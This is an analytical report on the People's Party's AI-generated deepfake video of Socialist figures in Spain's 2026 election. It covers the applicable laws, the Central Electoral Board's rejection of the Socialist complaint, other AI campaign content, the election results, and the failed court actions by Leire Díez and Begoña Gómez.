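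The largest platforms, including all three that carried the video, must also assess and reduce risks to elections. One measure the Act lists is prominently marking realistic fake images, sound and video of real people. The duty is to manage risk across the whole service, so a single unmarked video does not prove a breach. The European Commission supervises compliance and can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, but it cannot use this power against the PP.

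Data protection law can apply directly to the party. A recognisable face or voice is personal data, and the makers had to process real pictures and recordings to produce the copies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they needed a legal basis. They had no consent, so they would have had to rely on a legitimate interest in political criticism that outweighed the interests of the people copied. The regulation also requires countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, so the data protection agency would weigh satire against personal rights much as a court would in a civil claim, but a complaint would avoid the cost of a lawsuit. The maximum fine is 20 million euros, or 4 percent of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher, but fines are usually a tiny fraction of that.

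### The bills that parliament did not finish

The government had tried to settle how the law should treat realistic copies of people three months before the video. The cabinet approved a bill on honour, privacy and image on July 7, 2026, and Congress published it in the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales on July 27 as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica de protección civil de los derechos al honor* (2026). Members had until September 17 to propose amendments.

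Article 7.1.f of the bill would instead have made it an unlawful intrusion to use or spread an "extremely realistic" artificial version of someone's image or voice, whatever its content. The PP would then have needed the exception in article 8.3.c, which the drafters based on the AI Act. It covers realistic copies of people with a public office or a prominent profession, in works that are manifestly satirical, creative or fictional. If someone could mistake the copy for authentic, the publisher must disclose that it is artificial.

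The label would have mattered much more under the bill, because the PP could have lost the exception altogether if its label was inadequate. Under the 1982 law, the label is one of many circumstances a judge may consider. Gómez's status would have mattered more too, because the bill's exception repeats the old one's phrase about public office and prominent professions. The drafters listed realistic copies separately from "caricature or parody", which suggests they did not think the old exception clearly covered such copies.

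The bill would also have added the removal of real, manipulated or simulated images and voices to the list of measures a civil court can order before judgment. Courts can already order urgent measures, but an explicit rule would have left less to argue about during a short campaign.

Parliament's dissolution in early October almost certainly ended both this bill and the one on AI governance. Unfinished bills lapse when Congress dissolves, as happened to another initiative when Sánchez called the 2023 election (Constitutional Court text in BOE, 2026). The deadline for amendments to the image bill had passed less than three weeks before the dissolution, too little time for both houses to approve an organic law. The AI governance bill had been in Congress since June, but there is no sign that it reached a final vote. The new parliament would have to start again with both.

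An older government bill on protecting children online proposed making it a crime to spread realistic AI copies of people in sexual or gravely humiliating situations. The June 2026 text of the Penal Code does not include that crime. Even if the new parliament revives the image bill unchanged, its stronger remedies will not apply to the PP's video, because the bill keeps the 1982 law's remedies for anything published before the new law takes effect.

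| Rule | Test | Who may act | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calumny (Penal Code, 205–206) | Knowingly or recklessly false accusation of a crime | The offended person, by querella | 6 months to 2 years in prison, or a fine of 12 to 24 months |
| Insult (Penal Code, 208–209) | Serious injury to dignity | The offended person, by querella | Fine of 6 to 14 months |
| Misuse of image (Penal Code, 172 ter.5) | Advert or false profile that causes harassment or humiliation | The victim, by denuncia | 3 months to 1 year in prison, or a fine of 6 to 12 months |
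| Moral integrity (Penal Code, 173.1) | Degrading treatment with serious effects | Prosecutors or other accusers | 6 months to 2 years in prison |
| Organic Law 1/1982 | Unlawful intrusion into honour or image | The person shown, in a civil court | Removal, damages, publication of the judgment |
| Electoral law, article 53 | Prohibited advertising before the campaign | Electoral boards | Fine of 100 to 1,000 euros |
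| AI Act, article 50 | No clear disclosure of a deepfake | AESIA, under the lapsed bill | Up to 15 million euros, but no Spanish penalty law in force |
| Political advertising regulation | Missing information on a political advertisement | National authorities | Up to 6 percent of annual income or budget |
| Digital Services Act | Platform's failure to manage risks to elections | European Commission | Up to 6 percent of the platform's turnover |
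| GDPR | Use of a face or voice without a legal basis | Data protection agency | Up to 20 million euros, or 4 percent of a company's turnover |

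## The Central Electoral Board's rejection of the Socialist complaint

On November 19, 2026, ten days before the election, the Central Electoral Board rejected the Socialist party's complaint about the People's Party (PP) video. The Board found that the video did not breach the transparency required of parties, so it saw no reason to grant the Socialists' request to send the recording to prosecutors (Aduriz, 2026, *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado por pedir el voto*). The same day, it opened disciplinary proceedings against the PP's secretary general, Miguel Tellado, for asking for votes too early.

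### What the Board can do

The Board has eight judges and five professors, and the parties proposed only the professors, who could not decide a case alone. Members stay in office until a new Board replaces them in the next parliament, so the dissolution in October did not change who would rule on the video.

The electoral law lets the Board hear complaints, correct breaches of election rules, and fine private offenders up to 1,000 euros and public authorities up to 3,000. The Board can also issue binding instructions to provincial and local boards. It cannot try crimes or award damages to someone whose honour a party has injured, but it can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, who decide whether to pursue them.

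### What the Socialists asked for

Three days after the video appeared, the Socialists were still considering whether to report it, according to El Plural's *El PP lleva los ‘deepfakes’ a la campaña* (2026). They must have filed the complaint with the Board between then and November 19, but the exact date is unclear.

Aduriz mentions only the Socialists' request for a referral to prosecutors. The party may also have asked for a fine or for the video's removal, but any fine would have been trivial, and by November 19 the video had been online for 29 days and had probably reached most of its audience. A referral would have helped the Socialists far more, because they could have told voters that the electoral authority suspected the PP of a crime.

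However, a referral would have had limited legal effect. A case for calumny or insult would normally still have required the offended person to file a querella. Prosecutors could have looked at the misuse of someone's image, but Begoña Gómez had already filed her own complaint. Cruz Martín reports that Sánchez confirmed her filing on October 28.

The Board acted faster in another case, opening proceedings against Pedro Sánchez on October 15, nine days after the press conference that prompted them. Without the filing date, it is unclear whether the Socialists or the Board caused most of the delay over the video. The ruling came out early in the evening of November 19, the day of the televised debate between Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo.

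The Board examined the confession video, since El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026) names Leire Díez, Santos Cerdán, Gómez and José Luis Ábalos among the people recreated. An El País headline, quoted in Crónica Central's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra un vídeo* (2026), left some doubt by calling it the PP's video "about Sánchez". He does not appear in the confession video, and the PP had posted a different AI video of him the week before.

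The Socialists' transparency complaint concerned a video that had an AI label. The PP's images of Sánchez from the previous week would have made a stronger case for such a complaint because they had no label.

### A first complaint, probably dismissed on its merits

The Socialist filing that the Board rejected was probably an ordinary complaint rather than an appeal against an earlier ruling. Several outlets called it a *recurso*, which usually means an appeal, but El Español called it a *denuncia*, which here means a complaint. El Plural's *La JEC abre expediente a Tellado, rechaza el recurso del PSOE* (2026) uses both words for the filing, so journalists seem to have treated them as interchangeable.

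The date on Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026) could also mislead a reader. The entry is dated November 17, two days before the ruling, but reports that the Board had endorsed the video. It also covers Díez's separate court case, and the site updated it on November 19, so the site most likely added the ruling to an existing entry.

Reports also differ on whether the Board dismissed the complaint (*desestimación*), which means it considered the complaint and judged it unfounded, or refused to admit it, which means it declined to open the case. El Español reports a dismissal. El Plural reports a refusal to admit, although its headline uses "rejects" for this complaint and "does not admit" only for three complaints by Vox against the public broadcaster RTVE.

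The reported reasoning fits a dismissal better than a refusal to admit the complaint, because the Board reached a view on whether the video broke the rules. It does not settle the point, however, since a body can also refuse to admit a complaint when the facts described plainly break no rule. The result for the PP was the same either way, but a dismissal would give firmer guidance in later cases on what parties may publish.

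### The reasoning

The decision rested on transparency. The PP was open about having published the video, which it posted on its own accounts and its spokesman defended in public. As disclosure of how the video was made, the party could point to the words "content generated with AI", though they were small and faint.

It is unclear how closely the Board looked at the label's size or contrast. Its decision does not settle whether the label was "clear and distinguishable", as the EU's AI Act requires, because Spanish law had not made the Board responsible for enforcing that Act. The Board could accept a label as a sign of a party's openness even if the label was too hard to read to comply with the Act.

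El País' headline also quotes the phrase "novel instrument", presumably the Board's own description of AI. If so, the Board seems to have seen the video as familiar political criticism made with a new tool. The advantage of this approach is that an electoral authority can apply its existing rules without deciding whether a joke is fair. Its weakness is that a realistic copy of a person, unlike a poster or a speech, can make an accusation seem to come from the accused.

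Transparency was also a narrow test for this video, because the strongest objection to the video was that Gómez appeared to admit something she had never admitted. A larger label would not have changed the words, and the Bristol experiments suggest it would not have stopped many viewers from relying on them. The Board had to decide whether the PP had met its duties as a party, and a party can meet those duties even if viewers still rely on what they hear.

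The Board declined to involve prosecutors because it found that the PP had broken no rule. Its decision did not stop anyone from going to court. Two weeks later, a judge who examined Gómez's complaint found no criminal offence, Público reported. She was applying the Penal Code and was not bound by the Board's decision.

It is unclear how much weight the Board gave to freedom of expression, whether any member dissented, or what the PP argued before it. In public, the PP had defended the video as satire.

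### Why Tellado faced proceedings and the video did not

Tellado had asked for votes in an interview on the public channel TVE before the campaign began, according to headlines collected in Crónica Central's *La Junta Electoral Central abre expediente a Miguel Tellado* (2026). The Board's decision to open proceedings does not establish a breach, but it shows what the Board considers serious enough to examine. Its other decisions during the election help show what it did and did not allow.

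| Date (2026) | Subject | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| October 15 | Sánchez's press conference at the Moncloa | Opened proceedings |
| October 22 | Borja Sémper's request for votes on the radio | Reminded him of the rule |
| November 5 | Video of Sánchez running with a minister | Dismissed the PP's complaint |
| November 19 | Tellado's request for votes on television | Opened proceedings |
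| November 19 | Santiago Abascal's request for votes | Cleared him |
| November 19 | The PP's confession video | Rejected the Socialists' complaint |
| November 23 | Two ministers and an RTVE presenter | Opened proceedings |

Most of these cases concern either an early request for votes or the use of public office. Speaking at the seat of government the day after he called the election, Sánchez attacked the opposition and asked for a broader parliamentary majority. *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Sánchez por lanzar mensajes electoralistas* (Rey, 2026) reports that these remarks led to the proceedings. A prime minister may say such things at a party rally, but public institutions are expected to stay neutral under electoral law.

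The PP's complaint about the running video is the most useful comparison, because there too, one main party objected to the other side's video. It showed Sánchez running with Carlos Cuerpo, a member of his government. The Objective's *La Junta Electoral rechaza la denuncia del PP por el vídeo* (2026) reports that the Board found no electoral propaganda, no use of public resources and no express request for votes.

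The confession video passes two of those tests fairly easily. The PP posted it on party accounts, and none of its reported lines is a call to vote. It looks much more like propaganda than two men running, since its whole purpose was to damage a rival before an election. But the pre-campaign ban does not clearly cover an unpaid post on a party's own account, even if it is propaganda.

Tellado may be fined for asking people to vote for his party, while the party faces no fine for a video that invents confessions for six people. The rule he may have broken is meant to give all parties the same starting date, and it is easy to apply because anyone can check whether a speaker asked for votes. To judge the video's content, the Board would have had to decide what viewers understood and whether the accusations were fair, in the middle of a campaign and without a law on political deepfakes to guide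 it.

The Board did not apply even the simple rule uniformly. On October 22, the day after his party posted the video, the Board only reminded Sémper of the ban, although he had asked for votes in an interview with the radio station Onda Cero, according to RTVC's *La Junta Electoral recuerda a Sémper* (2026). It cleared the Vox leader, Abascal, in the same round of decisions that opened the case against Tellado. The exact wording may explain the difference, since an explicit appeal for votes is easier to penalise than a hint.

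These decisions do not suggest that the Board simply favoured the PP. It opened a case against the party's second most senior official on the day it rejected the Socialist complaint, and it had rejected the PP's complaint two weeks earlier. It did pursue several members of the government. Telecinco's *La Junta Electoral abre expedientes sancionadores* (2026) reported that on November 23 the Board opened proceedings against the ministers Félix Bolaños and Pablo Bustinduy and the RTVE presenter Silvia Intxaurrondo. But ministers have more ways to break these rules than opposition politicians do, because they can misuse public offices and press rooms.

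In another case, the Board referred a campaign called "Te cedo mi voto" ("I give you my vote") to prosecutors. The campaign encouraged citizens to vote on behalf of immigrants who had no right to do so. Díaz-Merry (2026), in *Elecciones generales 2026*, reports that the Board considered it contrary to the electoral law. The campaign concerned who decides how a vote is cast, which is much closer to the Board's central task than the content of a party's attack on its rivals.

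### Reactions, appeal and other regulators

The right-leaning site OKDiario announced in a headline that the Board "endorses" the PP's video, and Crónica Central reproduced the headline. This overstates the decision, because finding that a video breaks no electoral rule does not mean approving of it. El Español invited readers to watch the video in its own headline, so the Socialists' complaint also brought the video new attention ten days before the vote.

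The Socialists could challenge the decision in the administrative chamber of the Supreme Court, normally within two months, which would put the deadline in January 2027. No appeal is known. They might struggle to show that they had the right to bring one, because Spanish courts often hold that a complainant has no legal interest in having somebody else punished. A victory would also come too late to affect the election.

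A new instruction from the Board could be more useful for the next campaign. *Digitalización, desinformación, noticias falsas y garantías del derecho de participación política* (2025), a presentation from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, lists the Board's 2007 instruction on new technologies as a means of electoral propaganda and its 2011 instruction on the pre-campaign advertising ban. Both predate realistic AI video by more than a decade. The Board could tell parties how large a label must be, or ask them to state that the people shown never spoke the words, but a new offence would need an act of parliament.

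The decision left the data protection agency and AESIA, the AI supervision agency, free to reach their own conclusions. It is unclear whether either opened a case on the video. The data protection agency had the clearer power to act, since AESIA still had no Spanish law on penalties to apply.

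## Other AI-generated content in the campaign and the election result

The People's Party (PP) had circulated at least one other AI video about the 2026 election before the confession video. On October 7, two days after Pedro Sánchez called the vote, the party's Madrid branch was circulating one that warned that he "wants to lead us to a dictatorship" and told people not to vote by post, according to an elDiario.es headline reproduced in Crónica Central's *Se extienden vídeos generados por IA que alimentan el bulo del fraude* (2026). Other people were making much less restrained AI videos on the same theme that week.

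### Postal votes and invented postal workers

Also on October 7, the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es described more than ten AI-generated videos suggesting that the Socialists would steal postal votes. In one, according to Maldita.es' *La campaña de la IA ya ha arrancado* (2026), an elderly woman hands her envelope to a postal worker, who feeds it into a shredder and drops an envelope marked "PSOE" into a sack. In another, a young man with a mohawk, a Palestinian scarf and a postal service vest moves envelopes around before putting them in a ballot box. Others show a supposed employee of Indra, a technology company that transmits provisional results, collecting Socialist envelopes from a conveyor belt, and a man walking through a cemetery, picking up Socialist votes as they come out of the graves.

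Three accounts, which Maldita.es did not name, had shared the videos. One described its owner as an AI audiovisual creator who turned current affairs into "images, stories and satire". Another presented itself as a producer of digital content, and the third asked people to support its work by sharing it. Most of the videos came with a label or a sentence disclosing the use of AI. This was a better record of disclosure than that of the PP, which released unlabelled AI pieces about Sánchez a week later.

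The videos appeared on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and X, and some had already reached WhatsApp groups. When somebody saves a video and forwards it, a platform's label or a sentence in the caption is usually lost, but text inside the picture remains. The faint label on the confession video had this advantage. Nobody outside WhatsApp can count how many people saw the forwarded copies.

A viewer who knows that the postal worker is artificial may still think the video illustrates something real. An AI label doesn't contradict the claim of fraud, which the joke in captions such as "Your vote arrives... Sure" depends on. These videos also showed no identifiable person, so nobody had Begoña Gómez's reasons to go to court.

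The claim of fraud also spread without AI. Maldita.es' *¿Y el "pucherazo"?* (2026), whose title uses an old Spanish word for election rigging, counted at least 1,612 posts on X about supposed fraud between October 5 and November 28. There were more than 20 a day in the first three weeks, fewer than 14 a day from October 26 to November 15, and almost 85 a day in the last six days. The count includes all kinds of posts, so it doesn't measure the influence of the AI videos. The videos are an unlikely cause of the late surge, which came more than a month after they appeared.

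Hazte Oír, a Catholic campaign group and one of Gómez's accusers, published at least 78 of the posts. In the most viewed of these, which had about 88,000 views, the group warned that Sánchez could steal the election through postal voting and linked to a petition for the Central Electoral Board to suspend overseas voting. More than 53,000 people had signed the petition by November 30.

### Invented crowds, voters and polls

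Some AI videos favoured Sánchez. Maldita.es's *Bulos, desinformaciones y contexto sobre las elecciones generales del 29 de noviembre* (2026) describes TikTok videos presented as demonstrations supporting him across Spain. Some showed huge AI-generated crowds, while others used real footage of unrelated protests or festivals. It is unclear who made the videos, and they may not have helped him, since opponents can use fake crowds to suggest that he cannot draw real ones.

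A video about Vox was more like the PP's fake confessions. In it, an AI-generated Muslim immigrant says she will return to her country if Vox wins, because she doesn't work and her benefits would end. Maldita.es' *No, este vídeo de una mujer inmigrante y musulmana* (2026) first debunked the video in January 2026, and it was circulating again by November 6. The evidence that it was AI-generated included an AI label and a metallic voice. Unlike Gómez, the woman does not exist, but in both videos the accused person agrees with the accusation. Here the accusation is against a whole group, and no single member can easily answer it.

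Qué!'s *Deepfakes en la campaña electoral del 29-N* (2026), published the day before the official campaign began, also lists fake opinion polls. A fake poll hardly needs AI, since anyone can type plausible percentages into a chart. Neither did a video from late November that appeared to show the Socialists playing "Bailaré sobre tu tumba" ("I'll Dance on Your Grave") at a rally in Córdoba, because somebody had just replaced the soundtrack. Maldita.es could prove with the party's live broadcast that Sánchez and his colleagues had danced to "Aserejé", a pop song by Las Ketchup. The confession video has no such original to compare it with, because the six people never gave the speeches.

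### Who published it and how real it looked

These pieces of AI content differ in who published them and in whether a viewer could mistake the scene for a real event. The picture of elderly people in Paris counts as party material because Vox leader Santiago Abascal shared it, though that does not mean he or his party made it.

| | Could pass for a real scene | Plainly invented scene |
|---|---|---|
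| Party or party leader | The PP's confession video; the picture of Paris shared by Abascal | The PP's picture of Sánchez kissing José Luis Ábalos |
| Other accounts | A postal worker swapping a vote; crowds supporting Sánchez; the woman who will leave if Vox wins | Votes coming out of graves; an Indra worker filling a Socialist sack |

The PP would dispute where the table puts its video, since it defended the video as an obvious joke. However, the people in it look real, and a person talking to a camera is an ordinary sight. The cemetery video may have been just as well made, but it shows graves producing votes, so viewers do not need a label to know it is not real.

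A party's official account reaches more people than most anonymous accounts do. The PP's picture of Sánchez kissing Ábalos had about thirty times as many views on X as Hazte Oír's most viewed post about fraud. If a party and an anonymous creator publish equally misleading videos, the party's will usually do more harm because more people see it.

The Madrid branch's video on postal voting, the PP's pictures of Sánchez and the confession video all date from October 7 to 21. The dispute began on October 22, so these examples cannot show whether it changed any party's habits. The Board's ruling in the PP's favour gave the parties little reason to change.

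### The result of November 29

The PP won the election with 9.2 million votes, about a million more than the Socialists, but it needs Vox to govern. Turnout was 79.52 percent, just below the 1982 record of 79.97 percent (Naishadham and Wilson, *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain's national election, defeating Sánchez*, Associated Press, 2026). The vote totals in the table come from EcoAvant's *Resultado de las elecciones del 29N 2026 en mapas y gráficos* (2026), with 99.98 percent of the count complete. The shares are from slightly earlier in the count.

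| Party | Votes, 2023 | Votes, 2026 | Share, 2026 | Seats, 2023 | Seats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 8,160,837 | 9,202,910 | 32.54% | 137 | 132 |
| Socialist party | 7,821,718 | 8,168,202 | 28.87% | 121 | 116 |
| Vox | 3,057,000 | 4,554,762 | 16.09% | 33 | 52 |

The Associated Press gives the PP 132 seats, while EcoAvant gives it 133. The Associated Press figure is consistent with the combined total of 184 seats that Xinhua reported for the PP and Vox. A majority in Congress is 176 seats.

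Both large parties won more votes but fewer seats than in 2023, because many more people voted and Vox attracted a large share of the additional votes. *Claves del 29N*, an analysis for the public broadcaster RTVE, therefore describes both as losing support (Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán, 2026). The Socialists lost only five seats, and Sánchez's majority disappeared mainly because of losses further to the left. Frente Amplio, the alliance that succeeded Sumar, won 1.4 million votes, compared with Sumar's 3 million in 2023, and took only ten seats.

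Votes from Spaniards abroad then gave the Socialists a 117th seat, in A Coruña, at the expense of the Galician nationalist party BNG, though the Socialists still lost the election. El Español's *El voto CERA le da un escaño más al PSOE* (2026) reported the change on December 4, while the count was still going on. Claims that the Socialists were rigging the election had often focused on the overseas roll, because a law on historical memory had allowed many descendants of Spaniards to acquire nationality. The Supreme Court had provisionally removed 106,238 registrations, according to El Español's *Los primeros datos del voto CERA confirman el bandazo favorable al PSOE* (2026), but the roll was still the largest ever.

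### What the polls can show about the video

Polls already pointed to a PP government with Vox's support when Sánchez called the election, sixteen days before the confession video appeared. They still showed a majority for the two parties two weeks before the vote, according to a fact-checking headline in Crónica Central's *El escrutinio del voto exterior podría modificar la asignación de escaños* (2026). The PP was therefore likely to win even without the video, though the video could have gained or lost the party some votes.

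If the video won the PP 50,000 votes, the effect would be almost impossible to find in ordinary polls. The party's votes and share imply that about 28.3 million people cast a valid vote, so 50,000 more votes would have raised its share by less than 0.2 points. Two polls of 1,000 people each, one from before October 22 and one from after, cannot reliably detect a change smaller than about four points. To detect a change of 0.2 points, each poll would need more than 400,000 people.

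The polls would have shown a larger shift, but nobody could have confidently attributed it to the video. During the same weeks, Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo met in a televised debate, the courts were still handling the corruption cases, and the parties were campaigning on housing and immigration. The video could also have helped Sánchez, if the treatment of Gómez angered people who might otherwise not have voted.

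The video's effect on the vote is hard to estimate, but it would have had to be large to change the result. For the PP to finish behind the Socialists, about 517,000 of its voters would have had to vote Socialist instead, or roughly one for every four plays the video had by October 22. For the right to lose its majority, the PP and Vox would have had to win nine fewer seats. The experiments on deepfakes give no reason to expect an effect that large.

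El Español links to an analysis that attributes the PP's lead to voters who left the Socialists, with a net 525,000 moving to the PP. Each switch takes a vote from one party and adds one to the other, so 525,000 switches would widen the gap by 1.05 million. The gap grew by only about 696,000, from 339,000 in 2023, so the Socialists must have made up part of their losses elsewhere, probably including from some former Sumar voters. Because ballots are secret, the 525,000 figure is an estimate, and it cannot show when or why people switched. A voter who left the Socialists over corruption may have done so in June 2025, when the police report on Santos Cerdán came out, and never have seen the video.

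Oriol Bartomeus, a political scientist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, gives more weight to people who had not voted in 2023. He told Naishadham and Wilson that among those who planned to vote this time, pre-election polls had the PP beating the Socialists three to one. Both explanations can be partly right. New voters are the more interesting group for the video, because people who follow politics less closely may be less likely to know the cases behind the jokes. But they are also less likely to follow a party's account.

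Feijóo attacked the government over corruption and also blamed Sánchez for two fatal train crashes in 2026, the nationwide blackout of April 2025 and a border crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. After the eviction of an 87-year-old woman in Madrid set off protests, Sánchez had hoped that anger over housing costs would help him. Voters were hearing the video's accusation every day from politicians and in the news, which makes the video's effect even harder to isolate.

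A survey that interviewed the same voters before and after October 21, and asked whether they had seen the video, would be better evidence than a comparison of polls. But people who saw the video were probably more interested in politics, or closer to the PP, than those who did not, which could still bias the results. Only an experiment that randomly chose which Spanish voters saw the video could fully correct for this.

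### After the election

Sánchez conceded on election night and called it "a sad day for our country". When he resigned as leader, El Español reported that the Socialists would hold an extraordinary congress between the May 2027 regional elections and the summer. Francina Armengol, who leads the party until the congress, has said she will try to have a woman succeed Sánchez.

Feijóo met Abascal on Wednesday, December 2, to begin negotiating a government. They agreed to appoint a small team to work on a common programme, according to Europa Press' *Feijóo y Abascal se vieron el miércoles para empezar a negociar* (2026). Their parties already govern together in Extremadura, Aragón, Castilla y León and Andalusia.

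On December 6, Feijóo called the meeting "fruitful" and said he favoured having Vox in the cabinet. *Feijóo apuesta por tener a Vox en el Gobierno* (El Español, 2026) reported that he hoped to complete the agreement before the new parliament opens on December 23. However, he thought Congress was unlikely to elect him prime minister before January 6, according to *Feijóo defiende un Gobierno con Vox y aleja su investidura* (Elia, 2026). The same day, he accused Sánchez of calling the election early to stop the judicial investigations into the government and the Socialist party.

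## The court cases brought by Leire Díez and Begoña Gómez

At least three of the six people in the video took legal action over it. Leire Díez was the first, and her querella was in the news on the morning of October 23, a day and a half after the People's Party (PP) posted the video. Begoña Gómez's denuncia became public on October 28. El Plural's *Un juez cita al PP a un acto de conciliación* (2026) reports that Montse Mínguez, the Socialists' former spokeswoman, had also filed a complaint. None of the three is known to have won anything by December 6.

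| Person | Step | Where | Position on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Díez | Querella, reported October 23 | Audiencia Nacional | Rejected, reported October 27 |
| Díez | Conciliation, reported November 17 | Madrid civil court number 8 | PP summoned, outcome unknown |
| Gómez | Denuncia, announced October 28 | Judge María de Torres | Not admitted, reported December 3 |
| Mínguez | Complaint, reported November 17 | Unknown | No ruling known |

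### Díez's querella

In the video, the copy of Díez admits that she "hired thugs" to get Judge Beatriz Biedma "out of the way", according to El Español's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo con IA* (2026). Díez never said this. Biedma, who works in Badajoz in western Spain, led the investigation of Pedro Sánchez's brother David. Díez became known through leaked recordings about officers of the Civil Guard's UCO, and it is unclear what grounds the PP had for the line about thugs.

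Díez accused the PP of calumny with publicity, an offence against her moral integrity and digital impersonation, as El Plural's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por utilizar su identidad* (2026) reported. Calumny was the most promising accusation. Hiring thugs to remove a judge is a crime, unlike anything in Gómez's line about her university chair, so the party might have had to show that its claim was true or that it had reason to believe it. Impersonation was the weakest accusation, because the Penal Code has no general offence of that name.

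Díez wanted the party to take the post down and said its false claims damaged her honour, according to The Objective's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo con IA* (2026). Crónica Central's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por un vídeo* (2026) describes this as a request for provisional removal. A judge can order that long before deciding a case, but even then it would have come late because the video had spread so quickly.

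Díez also asked for the Civil Guard to search the PP's headquarters in Calle Génova, according to a headline from the newspaper El Correo that Crónica Central reproduced. The request made some legal sense, because only the individuals responsible could be guilty of calumny and the PP had not named them. But the party openly admitted publishing the video, and a judge could have asked it for the names. A police search of the main opposition party's offices five weeks before an election would have been far out of proportion to a video of less than a minute.

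The Audiencia Nacional, a Madrid court that handles terrorism, organised crime and large corruption cases from all over Spain, rejected the querella within days. Lillo (2026), in *La Audiencia Nacional rechaza la querella de Leire Díez contra el PP*, quotes the judge as calling it "a personal matter". The judge was probably referring to jurisdiction, since the court does not handle attacks on a private citizen's honour, which belong in an ordinary court.

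The judge also thought that Díez might have filed the querella to draw attention away from her own position as a suspect, and he called it an "anomalous" use of procedure. His suspicion was reasonable, since one of the investigations into Díez had been in the same court since at least December 2025 and her request for a search was certain to attract press coverage. But a person who wants publicity can still be the victim of a crime, and a suspect has the same right to her reputation as anybody else. If the court had no jurisdiction, the judge did not need to discuss her motives, which do not help to decide whether the video was calumny.

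The investigation into Díez was still open in December. A headline beside Rodríguez Corchado's *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez* (2026) reported that anti-corruption prosecutors wanted to question Díez and Santos Cerdán before deciding what to do about Pedro Sánchez, whom the UCO wanted the judge to treat as a suspect.

### The conciliation hearing

A conciliation hearing is a short meeting at which a court official asks the two sides of a dispute whether they can settle it. The official does not take evidence or decide who is right. If the sides agree, the agreement binds them. If they do not, or if the other side stays away, the court certifies that the attempt failed, and the person who asked for the hearing can then sue.

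In November, Madrid's civil court number 8 summoned the PP to a hearing of this kind with Díez, Crónica Central reported. Courts issue such a summons almost automatically when the request is properly written, so El Plural's headline about a judge summoning the party makes the event sound more serious than it was. The summons does not suggest that the civil court disagreed with the Audiencia Nacional's decision, which it was not reviewing.

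The hearing makes most sense as preparation for a second querella, since a case for calumny or insult requires a prior attempt at conciliation. Díez could hardly have obtained a certificate of such an attempt in the day and a half before she filed in October, so her calumny claim would probably have faced difficulty in any court. With the certificate, she could file again before an ordinary criminal judge until October 2027, because both offences have a one-year time limit.

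She may have had a civil claim in mind instead. Since April 2025, the parties to most civil disputes in Spain have had to try to settle before suing, but claims that protect fundamental rights, including the right to honour, are exempt. Díez could therefore have sued the PP for damages without a hearing first, so a new querella is the more likely explanation.

The outcome is not known. The law requires courts to hold these hearings within ten days of accepting the request, which suggests a date no later than late November, though courts do not always meet this deadline. An agreement seems unlikely. The PP had spent a month defending the video as satire, and the Central Electoral Board rejected the Socialists' complaint two days after the summons was reported, so the PP had little reason to apologise or delete anything.

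### Gómez's denuncia

Gómez chose a simpler legal route than Díez, but it offers no realistic chance of a conviction for calumny or insult. The exact filing date is unclear because the news came from Sánchez's podcast interview rather than from a court.

EITB and El Español said only that the complaint was about impersonation, so it is not clear which article of the Penal Code her lawyer relied on or how he made the argument about her dignity and honour. He could make a serious argument that the video degraded Gómez, because the PP had used her face and voice to make her disparage her own career, and a performance can degrade a person even if everyone knows it is false.

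Finding a crime that matched was difficult. Público reported that the judge later found neither hounding nor humiliation. Those are two of the three effects listed in article 172 ter.5, which covers using someone's image in adverts or false profiles. The third is harassment. She therefore probably examined the complaint mainly under that article, whether or not the lawyer had cited it.

### The decision not to open a case

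María de Torres, the judge named by Rodríguez Corchado, refused to admit the denuncia. The press reported the decision on December 3, four days after the election. She found that the PP's conduct did not match the offence Gómez had alleged or any other.

One of Judge De Torres's reasons was that Gómez's part in the Socialist campaign after the video "excludes harassment", and that Gómez's life had not changed in any way (Pozas, 2026, *El juzgado rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*). Another was that the video was political criticism protected by freedom of expression (Barrionuevo, 2026, *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*).

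Both Público and Pozas refer to "videos" in the plural. The judge may have meant copies on different platforms, or the complaint may have covered more than the confession video, possibly including the PP's island parody of March 2025. A second video would have helped her case a little, because the basic stalking offence requires repeated conduct, but two videos nineteen months apart would still fall far short of what usually counts as repeated conduct in law.

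Because the judge did not admit the case, nobody from the PP was tried or acquitted, and the judge did not have to establish who had made the video. Judges normally make such decisions without hearing witnesses, so Gómez probably had no opportunity to describe in person how the video had affected her. That makes the reasoning about her life the most questionable part of the decision.

### Whether campaigning rules out humiliation

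The judge's reasoning is fairly convincing on harassment. The basic stalking offence punishes conduct that disrupts the victim's daily life, and the Supreme Court has read it strictly. In judgment 324/2017, its first on the offence, the court found that a man who pestered a woman for about a week had not done enough to force her to change her way of life. Gómez has kept appearing at her husband's political events since the video, so this single video does not seem to have disrupted her routine.

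The article on misuse of a person's image lists humiliation as an alternative to harassment, so ruling out one does not rule out the other. It also contains no requirement that the victim's life change. De Torres concluded that there had been no humiliation, but the reported reason, Gómez's campaigning, is really a reason for finding no harassment.

People often carry on in public after being humiliated. An office worker whose colleagues share a degrading fake picture of her may come to work the next morning because she needs the job or refuses to let them see that it hurt, and nobody would conclude that the picture was harmless. Gómez had similar reasons to carry on. If she had withdrawn from the campaign, journalists would have asked why, and the PP could have presented her absence as embarrassment about the court case.

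If public activity counts against a complainant, a politician's spouse who wants the protection of the criminal law has to stay at home during the campaign. That would reward the party that published the video by removing one of its opponents' supporters from view, and it would give the party more freedom to target people resilient enough to keep appearing in public.

There are good arguments for the judge's position, however. The offence requires an actual effect on the victim, so a video in bad taste is not enough. A judge cannot observe a complainant's state of mind directly and has to look for outward signs. If Gómez had cancelled her appearances or sought medical help, her lawyer would surely have relied on it, so it would have been strange to treat the opposite behaviour as irrelevant. The denuncia may even have described no effect on her life, in which case De Torres was only pointing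 out that gap.

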